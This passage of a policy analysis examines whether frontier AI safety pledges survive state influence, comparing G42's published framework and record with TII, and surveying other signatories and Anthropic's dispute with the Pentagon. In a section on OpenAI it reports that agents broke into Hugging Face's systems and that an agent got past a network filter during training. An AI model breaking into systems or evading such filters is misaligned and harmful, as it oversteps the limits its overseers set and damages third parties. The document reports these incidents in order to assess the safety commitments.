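Each criterion gets one of seven marks, from 0% for no mention, through 25% for a partial answer and 50% for a decent one, to 100% for the highest possible standard. A promise that a company "may" do something scores lower than a promise that it "will". The researchers gave more weight to criteria they thought more important, and the four groups count equally towards the total. One researcher marked the first three groups, another marked governance, and two more reviewed everything. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 marks.

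G42's total comes out as the average of 17%, 18%, 24% and 38%, or about 24%.

| Framework | Elements found by METR (of 9) | SaferAI total | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
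| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

G42's total is clearly above the median of 18% but still low. The standard is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural for such a young field. A developer that copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve existing frameworks would score 54%.

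### Where G42's score comes from

G42 ranks third because of its governance score. Averaged over the other three groups, it scores about 20% and ranks fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Governance is the easiest part for a newcomer to write well because it can draw on the risk committees and auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades, whereas nobody has a settled method for deciding how much help with a biological weapon is acceptable.

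G42 scores 90% on four governance criteria: its risk committee, outside audits, channels for reporting breaches and promises to share information. Outside the governance criteria, it also scores 90%, the highest of any developer, for describing the security its models need at each level.

G42's 90% for its risk committee is less impressive than it looks. Meta and Amazon get 25% and 10% on this criterion, and everyone else gets zero. But OpenAI has a similar body, its Safety Advisory Group, which earned 90% under a separate heading for advisory committees. G42's board is unusual mainly because it formally helps run the process as well as giving advice.

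G42 earned part of its SaferAI mark for sharing information by promising details to the UAE government, which is not an outside party because its national security adviser chairs the company. Like the Seoul commitments, SaferAI's criterion does not account for such ties.

G42's marks are low elsewhere. Its framework gives no figure for how often a filter may fail before a user can "reliably" get weapons advice, and no developer scores above 10% for giving such figures. G42 scored 25% on outside testing of its safeguards, which it makes optional.

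### SaferAI marked a text it had helped to write

SaferAI contributed to G42's framework and then ranked it third, an obvious conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes. METR is not an independent source either, since G42 credits it with helping too.

There are two concerns about G42's score. The researchers may have gone easy on a client or partner, and G42 may have written its text with advisers who knew what a good score would require. The criteria come from a risk-management framework that SaferAI researchers developed, so G42 may have had advice from the organisation behind the criteria. Such help would not make the marks false, because the clauses are in the text and G42 agreed to them, but it would make the score weaker evidence of how the company thinks about risk.

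The marks for audits show some evidence of leniency. SaferAI gave G42 only 25% for promising internal audits to verify compliance with its policy, because checking compliance is not the same as checking whether the safeguards work. It gave G42 90% for promising external audits, also to verify compliance, partly because G42 promises to consult outside experts. Anthropic got 75% for outside reviews that it expressly limits to procedure. G42's external audits may be broader, but the clause SaferAI quotes does not establish this.

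Other marks, however, suggest that the grader was not trying to help G42. On commitments to halt work, xAI got 50% for saying it "may" temporarily shut a system down, while G42 got 25% or less for a rule that it "must" pause.

A stricter marker probably wouldn't change the ranking. If the twenty governance criteria counted equally, cutting all four of G42's 90% marks to 50% would lower its governance score by eight points and its total by two, and it would still be ahead of Meta. It would have to lose about six points overall to fall to the median. Still, SaferAI's work is more useful for the clauses it quotes than for placing G42 exactly third.

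### Promises on paper

SaferAI scored only what the frameworks contain, so a developer can score well without following its framework, or badly because it left careful practices out of it. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI as an example of a broken promise, because it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. G42 has produced a *Responsible AI Transparency Report* under its promise of transparency, but the report's existence does not establish that the company ran the tests or hired the auditors.

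Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies behind the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious documents because they face less pressure to act on them. This seems plausible for G42. Its promise to pause doesn't restrict the company until one of its models comes close to a threshold, whereas a similar promise from OpenAI could delay its next product. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five leading developers, and in several of those cases the company was G42.

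## Whether G42 and private signatories did what their frameworks say

G42 has kept its promises to set up committees and produce documents. There is almost no public evidence on whether it has kept the promises that would matter most if a model became dangerous, which are to test the model and to let outsiders check the company's work.

### G42's promises as a dated checklist

G42 set its timetable in months. Counting from the framework's publication in February 2025, the first phase ended in August 2025 and the second in February 2026. The last two columns of the table distinguish cases where a company has not said whether it did what its framework says from cases where it did not do it.

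| Promise | Due | Evidence that G42 did it | Evidence that G42 failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up governance | August 2025 | committee described in October 2025 | none |
| Put basic security in place | August 2025 | nothing public | none |
| Scale up red-teaming, monitoring and safeguards | February 2026 | general statements in October 2025, nothing later | none |
| Publish a yearly transparency report | from February 2026 | first report in October 2025 | no risk assessments in it, though G42 promised some |
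| Have a yearly outside audit | from February 2026 | nothing public | none |
| Test frontier models for biological and cyber abilities | throughout | no result for any named model | none |

The main evidence is G42's transparency report, which describes a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee that approves high-risk uses and checks compliance. This is probably the Frontier AI Governance Board of February 2025 with a new name and more duties, but G42 does not explain the change. The report uses three slightly different names for the committee and lists no members.

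G42 also describes a higher body, the RAI (responsible AI) Executive Council, as "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not yet started work two months after the governance phase ended. The safety framework did not promise this council, so a late start would not breach the framework.

The report is informative about procedure, noting for example that G42 has given 92% of its full-time staff basic AI training and set up a repository to track every model it develops. It also explains how G42 assesses risk before development, deployment and procurement. But G42 said in its February announcement that the report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments", and it includes no completed assessment. This is the only item on the checklist where the public record points to a failure, and the failure is partial.

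G42 requires both automated and manual red-teaming, but it describes its work on evaluating high-risk areas as ongoing. The evaluation tools it highlights are MEDIC, which grades medical language models, and AraGen, which grades answers in Arabic. Neither measures whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A more relevant tool is the "X-Risks Leaderboard", which G42 launched with the framework and which tests models on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to Fast Company Middle East's *G42 unveils frontier AI Safety Framework to strengthen AI governance*. The leaderboard would suit the framework's preliminary check against outside models, but the transparency report does not mention it.

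G42 wrote in October 2025 that "we will conduct annual external governance audits". The framework was then eight months old, so the first audit was not yet overdue. G42's *Publications* page still listed no audit in February 2026. That month G42 (2026) announced a memorandum with Credo AI, an AI governance company, on promoting responsible AI in the Global South, but the partnership is not a check on G42. G42 is not known to have published an audit or a second transparency report since.

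### K2 Think and its safety tests

The two versions of K2 Think are the most capable models G42 has helped launch since February 2025. G42 launched them with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university in Abu Dhabi. The first came out in September 2025, a month after G42 was due to have its governance in place.

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name, built from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The developers trained it on worked examples of long reasoning, then rewarded it for correct answers to nearly 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and other fields. They claim "frontier performance", mainly in mathematics, and have released the weights and put the model on a free public website.

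Version 2, released in January 2026, is a 70-billion-parameter model built on the university's own base model. It scores 73% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 50% for TII's Falcon-H1-34B.

MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that in the developers' tests before release, the model gave safe answers 97% to 98% of the time in three broad areas, including violence and misinformation, and 83% of the time in a fourth, covering privacy and physical safety. MBZUAI rated the risk in that fourth area "Critical" and released the model anyway. It does not define the label there.

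The model refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). MBZUAI calls this an improvement of over 66% on previous releases. If that is a relative increase, the earlier K2 Think, which G42 helped launch in September 2025, would have refused at most 54%.

These tests measure whether a model is willing to help, but G42's thresholds concern what it is able to do. Refusals also offer little protection once the weights are public. Neither the announcement nor the model card, IFM's *K2 Think V2*, mentions a test of what the model could contribute to a biological weapon or a cyberattack if it did not refuse. The announcement links to a longer safety report, which MBZUAI says covers robustness, refusals and resistance to manipulation.

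The framework's preliminary check, which compares a model with an outside model clearly below the threshold, might have made such tests unnecessary. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk when it released the model in April 2025, and o3 outscored K2 Think version 2 by ten points on GPQA Diamond. G42 could have compared K2 Think with a model like o3 and published the result in a sentence. GPQA Diamond is a rough guide to weapons knowledge, but a published comparison would have shown that someone had made the check.

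Magic's framework would probably have required more. Cheng and colleagues report that the first K2 Think reached 56.4% on LiveCodeBench after the first stage of its training, and Magic promised full tests for dangerous capabilities at 50%.

### Whether G42's framework covers a joint release

It is unclear how much of K2 Think is G42's. Everyone credited on the technical report works at MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, and the sample instructions on the model card describe the institute as the model's creator. The publicity gives G42 a larger role. MBZUAI presented the first K2 Think as a joint launch with G42, and in a press release for the second (MBZUAI, 2026), G42, the chip company Cerebras and the institute announced the model together.

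If G42 only lent its name to K2 Think, the model belongs to MBZUAI, a university that has not signed the Seoul commitments, so they did not require anyone to test it. If G42 co-developed the model, its framework should apply, and G42 would have had to judge that K2 Think was below both the biological and cyber thresholds before an open release. G42 has not published such a judgement.

G42's general rules might also apply to K2 Think. The company reviews AI from outside vendors using a checklist of more than forty questions, and it writes conditions of use for models that leave the group. If G42 uses K2 Think in its own products, it should have reviewed the model even if it considers it an outside vendor's work. The conditions of use would be hard to enforce on people who have downloaded the weights.

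The better reading is that a signatory should apply its framework to any model it launches under its own name. Otherwise it could avoid its promises by having a partner do the final release. G42 and its partner, MBZUAI, are also closely linked. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, sits on MBZUAI's board, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a G42 director, chairs its trustees, according to News of Bahrain. The two organisations could easily have agreed which of them would do the testing.

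G42's strongest reply would be that K2 Think is not frontier AI. That argument is sound on capability, since version 2 scores 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions. However, the press release calls the base model "frontier-class". As with TII, the larger problem is that the public does not know which rules G42 would apply to a stronger joint model.

### What private signatories did

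The private signatories have broken, changed and kept promises, and each of these needs a different judgement.

xAI broke one by releasing Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks later. In it, xAI names the model's expert-level biology as the "area of highest concern", with results well above those of human experts. It also reports that outside testers found Grok 4 less capable than a human professional at carrying out complete cyberattacks. The public had therefore been using the model for weeks before it could read the most worrying finding. The late card does not establish whether xAI ran the tests late or only published them late.

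xAI did better with its next model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, reports that it ran the evaluations before release on a near-final version. In the July 2026 grades, however, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It explained the change publicly, as the Seoul commitments require, but paragraph IV of those commitments did not change. If a competitor was close behind and Anthropic kept developing a model it could not make safe enough, it could be following its own framework while breaking the Seoul pledge.

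Revisions also make it harder to judge whether a company followed its framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. A fair check has to compare each decision with the version in force at the time, so a model released in January 2026 should be judged against version 2.2, including its pause promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a record of changes, an outsider could easily judge a company against the wrong version.

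OpenAI provides the best evidence that a private signatory will stop work even when stopping hurts it. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. It paused much more in September, after an agent got past a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

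These decisions are in the spirit of paragraph IV, but they mostly followed incidents, so they are weaker evidence that OpenAI acts on thresholds it wrote in advance. A closer test came on 1 September, when OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk. Its framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as at release. OpenAI began a limited release two days later and restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. That may well satisfy the framework, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

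OpenAI now also has two documents to follow, its older Preparedness Framework and one it wrote for the EU's code of practice. They overlap, and OpenAI says it will use the Preparedness Framework where its own practices go beyond the law. If it broke a promise that appears only in that framework, European regulators might have no grounds to act.

### A study of promises to the White House

The closest thing to a systematic test of company conduct covers the White House commitments, not the Seoul ones. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on eight commitments made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. Ten of the sixteen also signed at Seoul, but none of those ten is state-tied.

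They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers or has a programme to detect insider threats. They then checked each of the 16 companies against every indicator, using documents the company itself had published up to 31 December 2024. A company got one point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise.

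The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13%. Scores for protecting model weights averaged only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Five of those eleven had also signed the Seoul commitments: Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and NVIDIA.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score zero either because it did nothing or because it did not disclose what it did. Secrecy is a reasonable explanation for some of the low scores on weight security, since publishing details of a company's defences could help thieves. The method can also be too generous because it excludes leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company that described a good programme and then ignored it would keep its score.

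By the same rule, G42 would get one point for having a governance committee, one for its transparency report, and none for audits or for tests of named models.

### Why silence is hard to read

Anyone can check whether xAI published a model card, so the absence of one was enough to establish the breach. G42 promised to commission an audit but not to publish the findings, so outsiders could not tell an unpublished audit from one that never happened. They also cannot check whether G42's governance board receives the half-yearly internal reports.

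G42's silence is some evidence that it had no audit, and the evidence is stronger the more likely G42 would have been to announce one. Suppose the chance that G42 had an audit was 50% before anyone looked for an announcement. Its silence lowers that chance to 23% if it would announce a completed audit 70% of the time, but only to 44% if it would announce one 20% of the time. G42 publicises matters as small as a memorandum of understanding, which supports the 23% figure, but the 50% starting point is a guess.

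An audit with a published conclusion would replace the guess. The auditor could see test logs, access records and meeting minutes, then state whether the company had followed its framework without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, have developed ways for independent parties to carry out such reviews. The auditor would still need clear promises to check. Stelling and colleagues conclude that vague wording makes it difficult to determine whether companies have kept their commitments.

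State ties make the problem somewhat worse at G42. A private American signatory faces scrutiny from reporters and former employees and, increasingly, legal requirements. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The UAE controls its press tightly, and a G42 employee who exposed a broken promise would be accusing a company chaired by the country's national security adviser. In its transparency report, G42 names a UAE ministry as the body that oversees AI, and that ministry belongs to the same government as G42's chairman.

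The people most likely to know whether G42 followed its framework also have reasons to keep that private. G42's Executive Council reports to the board and, "as required", to shareholders, who include the state fund Mubadala. The state is not the only party with inside knowledge, because Microsoft's president is on the board, and Microsoft has its own safety framework and reputation to protect. But a director who learned of a breach would normally raise it with the board, not in public.

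## What the cases show about pledges under state influence

TII and G42 are the natural pair to compare because both have their headquarters in Abu Dhabi, some of the same officials oversee them, and the UK government announced their signatures in the same list. G42 published a safety framework before the deadline, and TII has never published one. The two organisations differ in how tightly the government controls them, but also in ways that have little to do with the state, so government control may not explain why only G42 published.

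| | TII | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold of the state | Abu Dhabi owns it through a research council | Mubadala has a stake, and the national security adviser is chairman |
| Foreign shareholders | none | Microsoft and Silver Lake |
| Assurances to the US government | none known | binding agreement with Microsoft, April 2024 |
| US chip approval, November 2025 | not among the recipients | up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips |
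| Main activity | research, with models anyone can download | selling AI and computing services |
| Safety framework | none | February 2025 |

### Microsoft's terms

Five weeks before the Seoul summit, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract between the companies, which they drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It binds them to apply "world-class best practices" to the secure and responsible development of AI. According to Microsoft (2025), the agreement requires them to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity and physical security, export controls and technology transfer, data protection and responsible AI, and checks on customers' identities.

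G42 therefore already had a foreign partner that could hold it to promises about how it develops AI when it signed in Seoul. Microsoft signed the commitments too, and Smith spoke for it in the British press release. If G42 had missed the deadline, Smith, as a G42 director, would have had to explain why Microsoft had kept the pledge and G42 had not.

That is a plausible motive, but no public source confirms it. Neither of Microsoft's announcements mentions capability thresholds or the Seoul commitments, and the companies are not known to have published the agreement. Politically, the deal also had more to do with China than with dangerous models. GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* cites a New York Times report that the Biden administration "largely orchestrated" the investment, partly to push back against Chinese influence. G42, which had promised to drop its Chinese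 suppliers, was also selling its investments in China, according to Middle East AI News. An agreement meant to stop American technology from leaking to China would need guards on data centres and checks on customers, but it would have no obvious need for a threshold on biological weapons.

G42's framework only partly matches what Washington wanted. SaferAI gave it the highest mark of any developer for describing how it will protect its models from theft, which is close to what Washington wanted. But METR and SaferAI, which helped with the text, probably had more influence on its thresholds, which resemble those of other developers. Microsoft's terms may better explain why G42 wanted a framework than what G42 put in it.

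### American chips

G42 also depends on the US government for hardware. The Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it meets "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The department's export-control bureau monitors compliance. G42 (2025) said that the approval would speed up Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that it is building for OpenAI. It added that its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips under rules the department had approved.

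The approval came nine months after G42 published its framework, so the framework was not part of a simple trade for chips. G42 may still have published with future chips in mind. Microsoft had already obtained licences under the Biden administration to send chips to its own data centres in the UAE, and it credits its work on meeting strict security conditions. G42 could see that careful paperwork helped win licences in Washington.

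Whether the safety framework is part of that paperwork is unknown, because the department has not published its requirements. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended that it publish them. If adherence to the framework is a condition, an outside party could punish G42 for breaking its promise to pause development, which no outside party can do under the Seoul commitments. If the conditions cover only theft, smuggling and reporting, G42 could abandon its biological threshold and keep its chips.

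TII is probably under less of this pressure. The department's statement names only G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, as recipients. TII's largest model since the summit has 34 billion parameters, and an institute that trains models of that size needs far fewer chips than a company that builds data centres for OpenAI.

### Customers and owners

G42 sells to banks, hospitals, energy companies and governments, and its partners in Stargate UAE include OpenAI and NVIDIA, both Seoul signatories. Such customers and partners ask suppliers for policies before signing contracts. TII releases its Falcon models openly, and people who download them don't ask it for policies, which may have given it a further reason not to publish any.

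Commerce alone cannot explain why G42 published, because Mistral and MiniMax also sell AI services and published nothing. The difference may be that G42 had to overcome suspicion and stood to gain a great deal if it succeeded. The US government distrusted both G42 and Zhipu, but it offered G42 an American investor and, later, chips, while it blacklisted Zhipu a few weeks before the publication deadline. Only G42 had a clear reason to expect a reward for publishing a reassuring document.

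State control may have weakened TII's pledge because nobody with power over TII asked for a framework. TII has no foreign shareholder, Microsoft director or large customers who could have insisted on one. It seems less likely that TII was ordered not to publish, since some of the people who oversaw it also oversaw a company that did publish a framework.

The companies may also differ less in state control than their share registers suggest. Microsoft, a G42 shareholder with a seat on its board, calls G42 "the UAE's sovereign AI company". If that description is accurate, state control explains less of the difference between the cases, and foreign exposure explains more. The evidence for foreign exposure is circumstantial, but this explanation fits the dates and also accounts for Zhipu.

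G42 does not seem to have set an example at home. Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework* that the framework could serve as a model for others, but TII, the obvious candidate to follow it, has not done so.

### Two arguments from the same facts

People who want to know whether safety pledges hold under state influence can draw opposite lessons from Abu Dhabi. The optimistic argument goes like this:

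1. The state has influence over G42 through its chairman and a state shareholder.
2. G42 published a safety framework on time, and SaferAI scored it above the median.
3. A pledge that leads to such a text has survived.
4. So a safety pledge can survive state influence.

A pessimist would start from TII:

1. Abu Dhabi controls TII more completely than it controls G42.
2. TII published nothing, and G42 published a framework.
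3. No other difference between them explains the gap.
4. So a pledge weakens as state control grows.

These conclusions are compatible, because a pledge might survive in one state-linked company even if pledges do worse, on average, the more control a government has. The optimistic argument claims less, and it depends on what "survived" means in its third premise. The pessimistic argument depends on its own third premise, and Microsoft, the chips and the business model all count against that premise.

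### Five objections

There are only three cases, which weakens the pessimist's claim of a trend more than the optimist's claim, since one example is enough to show that something can happen. Zhipu also goes against the trend, because Chinese local governments have less control over it than Abu Dhabi has over G42, yet it published nothing. The pessimist can reply that Zhipu puts Beijing's pledge ahead of Seoul's, but that explains Zhipu by something other than state control, and the pessimist had assumed that nothing else mattered.

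TII's silence is weak evidence even by itself. Of the other nineteen signatories, seven (37%) published no framework. TII's silence would be certain if a state owner always prevents publication, and would have a 37% chance if ownership makes no difference, so it favours the first view by about 2.7 to 1. If these are the only two possibilities, someone who was 10% sure of the first view beforehand should now be about 23% sure.

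Both Emirati signatories were already tied to the state when they signed. If a government nationalised a private signatory, it would inherit a promise made by private managers without ever having agreed to it. G42's record is therefore only weak evidence that a pledge would survive nationalisation.

Most of the large private signatories have a published framework and staff whose job is to run it, whereas TII had no framework to withdraw. A new owner that wanted to loosen a private signatory's framework would either leave a trace or, by changing the text silently, break the promise to explain changes. The pessimist's argument that an owner that lets its own institute miss a deadline would hardly do more for a pledge somebody else had signed has some force, but it overlooks this difference.

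No Seoul signatory is known to have become government-owned since signing. Zhipu offers the closest comparison of a signatory before and after state investment, because it signed four months before the first large state fund bought a stake. It published no framework in those four months or afterwards, so outsiders could see no change after the state invested.

The pledge has not yet required TII or G42 to give up anything. TII's Falcon models are far behind the frontier, and G42 has not reported that any of its models reached a threshold, so optimism about the pledge rests on an untested promise. Publishing a safety framework opened G42 to criticism over a missing audit, but that is a small burden compared with cancelling a product.

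Publishing a document is the easiest part of the pledge, and Magic did it with a short policy and modest models. If TII did not do even this, a pessimist would see little reason to expect it to do the harder parts. People do neglect paperwork about remote dangers and still take a real one seriously, and TII might too, but outsiders cannot rely on that.

G42's public record covers its committees and documents but includes no audits or tests of named models. This suggests that the duty to publish survived state influence, but doesn't show that the pledge as a whole did. The result is still meaningful, since eight signatories failed to publish.

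The same objection gives TII little help, because the pledge required a published document, so failing to publish is itself conduct.

G42 may have published its framework because of pressure from Microsoft and Washington. If so, the framework is evidence about American influence on an Emirati company, and the Emirati state's influence may have been irrelevant. The case would still support the optimistic claim that a pledge can survive, even if it took foreign help, but the lesson would apply only to state-linked companies that need something from a government or investor who cares about safety. A developer with its own chips and a large home market may not be in that position.

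The pessimist can reply that foreign pressure reached G42 because the state did not own all of it. Microsoft could buy shares in G42 and take a seat on its board, which it could not do with a government institute funded from the emirate's budget. Full state control might therefore weaken a pledge by keeping such partners out. If so, the pessimist's third premise is less wrong than it looked, since state control makes a difference partly by determining whether foreign investors can get in. Even without a change in ownership, a foreign customer or evaluator could make TII's framework a condition of working with it, though nobody is known to have tried this.

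### Whether the UAE treats the pledge as its own

An owner that regards a promise as its own has a reason to make sure its institute keeps it. The closest thing to a statement of the UAE's position is the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which ministers agreed on 22 May 2024, a day after TII and G42 signed. The UAE is named as a signatory in the text, in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* and in Computer Weekly's list. It was not among the ten countries that joined the EU in the leaders' Seoul Declaration of 21 May, published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Little follows from this, since most countries at the summit were not in that group either.

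The ministers recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. They also recognised a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks, and planned to work with developers to identify thresholds before the Paris summit. In the same statement, they reaffirmed "the particular responsibility of developers" for the safety of these systems.

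When the developer is private, it makes sense for the government to write rules and arrange tests while the company answers for its models. In TII's case the state has both roles. Abu Dhabi could have produced a framework as the institute's owner, and the UAE, whose government had just recognised a role in managing such risks, could have asked for one. Neither is known to have done so. The UAE has a reasonable defence, because the statement covers only frontier models, which Falcon is not, and ministers mostly "recognized" and "acknowledged" things without committing to do them by a date.

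The ministers did not mention the pledge that sixteen developers had made the day before. In Paris nine months later, the UAE and other governments only "noted" it. Officials were more forthcoming about American chips. G42's announcement of the export approval quotes Khaldoon Al Mubarak, as secretary general of Abu Dhabi's council on AI policy, saying that the decision reflected the trust between the UAE and the United States. Cabral's report on the safety framework quotes only G42's chief executive. The contrast is slight evidence, since a chip deal between two governments naturally attracts official comment, but it fits the idea that the state saw the chips as its business and the safety framework as the company's.

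G42's text also departs from what the UAE's ministers had agreed. Under paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy, signatories should align their thresholds with international agreements to which their home governments are party. The ministerial statement is the clearest list of severe risks the UAE has endorsed, though it is not a treaty. Of the three dangers it lists, G42 set a threshold only for biological weapons, not for chemical weapons or models that evade human oversight. Several private signatories have similar gaps. If Abu Dhabi's officials had written the framework, they would probably have started from the list their ministers had approved nine months earlier.

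All this suggests that the government let its developers sign and then took little interest. G42's pledge may have survived because the state did not mind it, so its survival gives no assurance that a pledge the state dislikes would last.

### When a government presses a private signatory

The best-documented case of a government objecting to a signatory's safety terms involves a private company in the United States, Anthropic. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report* (2026), Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2024 and renewed it in 2025 on the condition that the Pentagon not use its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on the terms of all the department's AI contracts, and the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of the models.

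Anthropic refused, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the designations punishment in a contract dispute. The company sued over both and got opposite rulings.

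| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | designation unlawful | designation upheld, two judges to one |
| What the law requires | a risk from an adversary | a risk from any person, without malicious intent |
| Why the Pentagon acted | retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

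The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic acted without malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The court read the other law more broadly and found it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. Among other evidence, it cited an occasion when Claude, Anthropic's model, declined to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

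Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

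The dispute was over conditions in a contract, not Anthropic's safety framework. The Seoul commitments do not ban military surveillance, and Anthropic could have accepted the Pentagon's wording without breaking them. But the appeals court's reasoning concerns a kind of safeguard that the commitments name. Paragraph III lists changes to a system's behaviour as safeguards, and these include training a model to refuse certain requests. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could itself constrain military operations. If the ruling stands, a developer that sells to the Pentagon has a commercial reason to train fewer refusals into its models, regardless of what its framework promises.

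The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how leverage differs from ownership. The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and tell its contractors to do the same, but it had to defend that decision in court, and Anthropic kept its two conditions. An owner could have changed those conditions through the board. Outsiders would probably not know if officials in Abu Dhabi had asked TII or G42 to drop a safety clause, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence that nobody asked.

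The American evidence is also biased toward refusals. Anthropic's case is public because the company refused to accept "any lawful use." A private signatory that quietly accepted it would have produced no lawsuit, so government leverage may change more safety terms than are publicly known.

State influence can also push companies toward stricter or looser safeguards. Within four months, the same US administration demanded stricter security from G42 in exchange for chips and looser terms from Anthropic in exchange for a contract. In both cases it was protecting its own interests, which included keeping its technology from rivals and preserving its freedom to act in war.

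The cases suggest which parts of a framework would be at risk if a government took over a signatory. A state has little reason to loosen a threshold meant to stop novices from making biological weapons, because those weapons could kill its own citizens. It has more reason to remove limits on what its armed forces may do with a model, and perhaps promises to pause development while a rival country continues. G42's framework has no published rule on how the UAE government may use its models, so the state had nothing of that kind to remove. An official judging whether a state would respect a pledge could learn more from a clause that limits the state than from any number of clauses aimed at terrorists.
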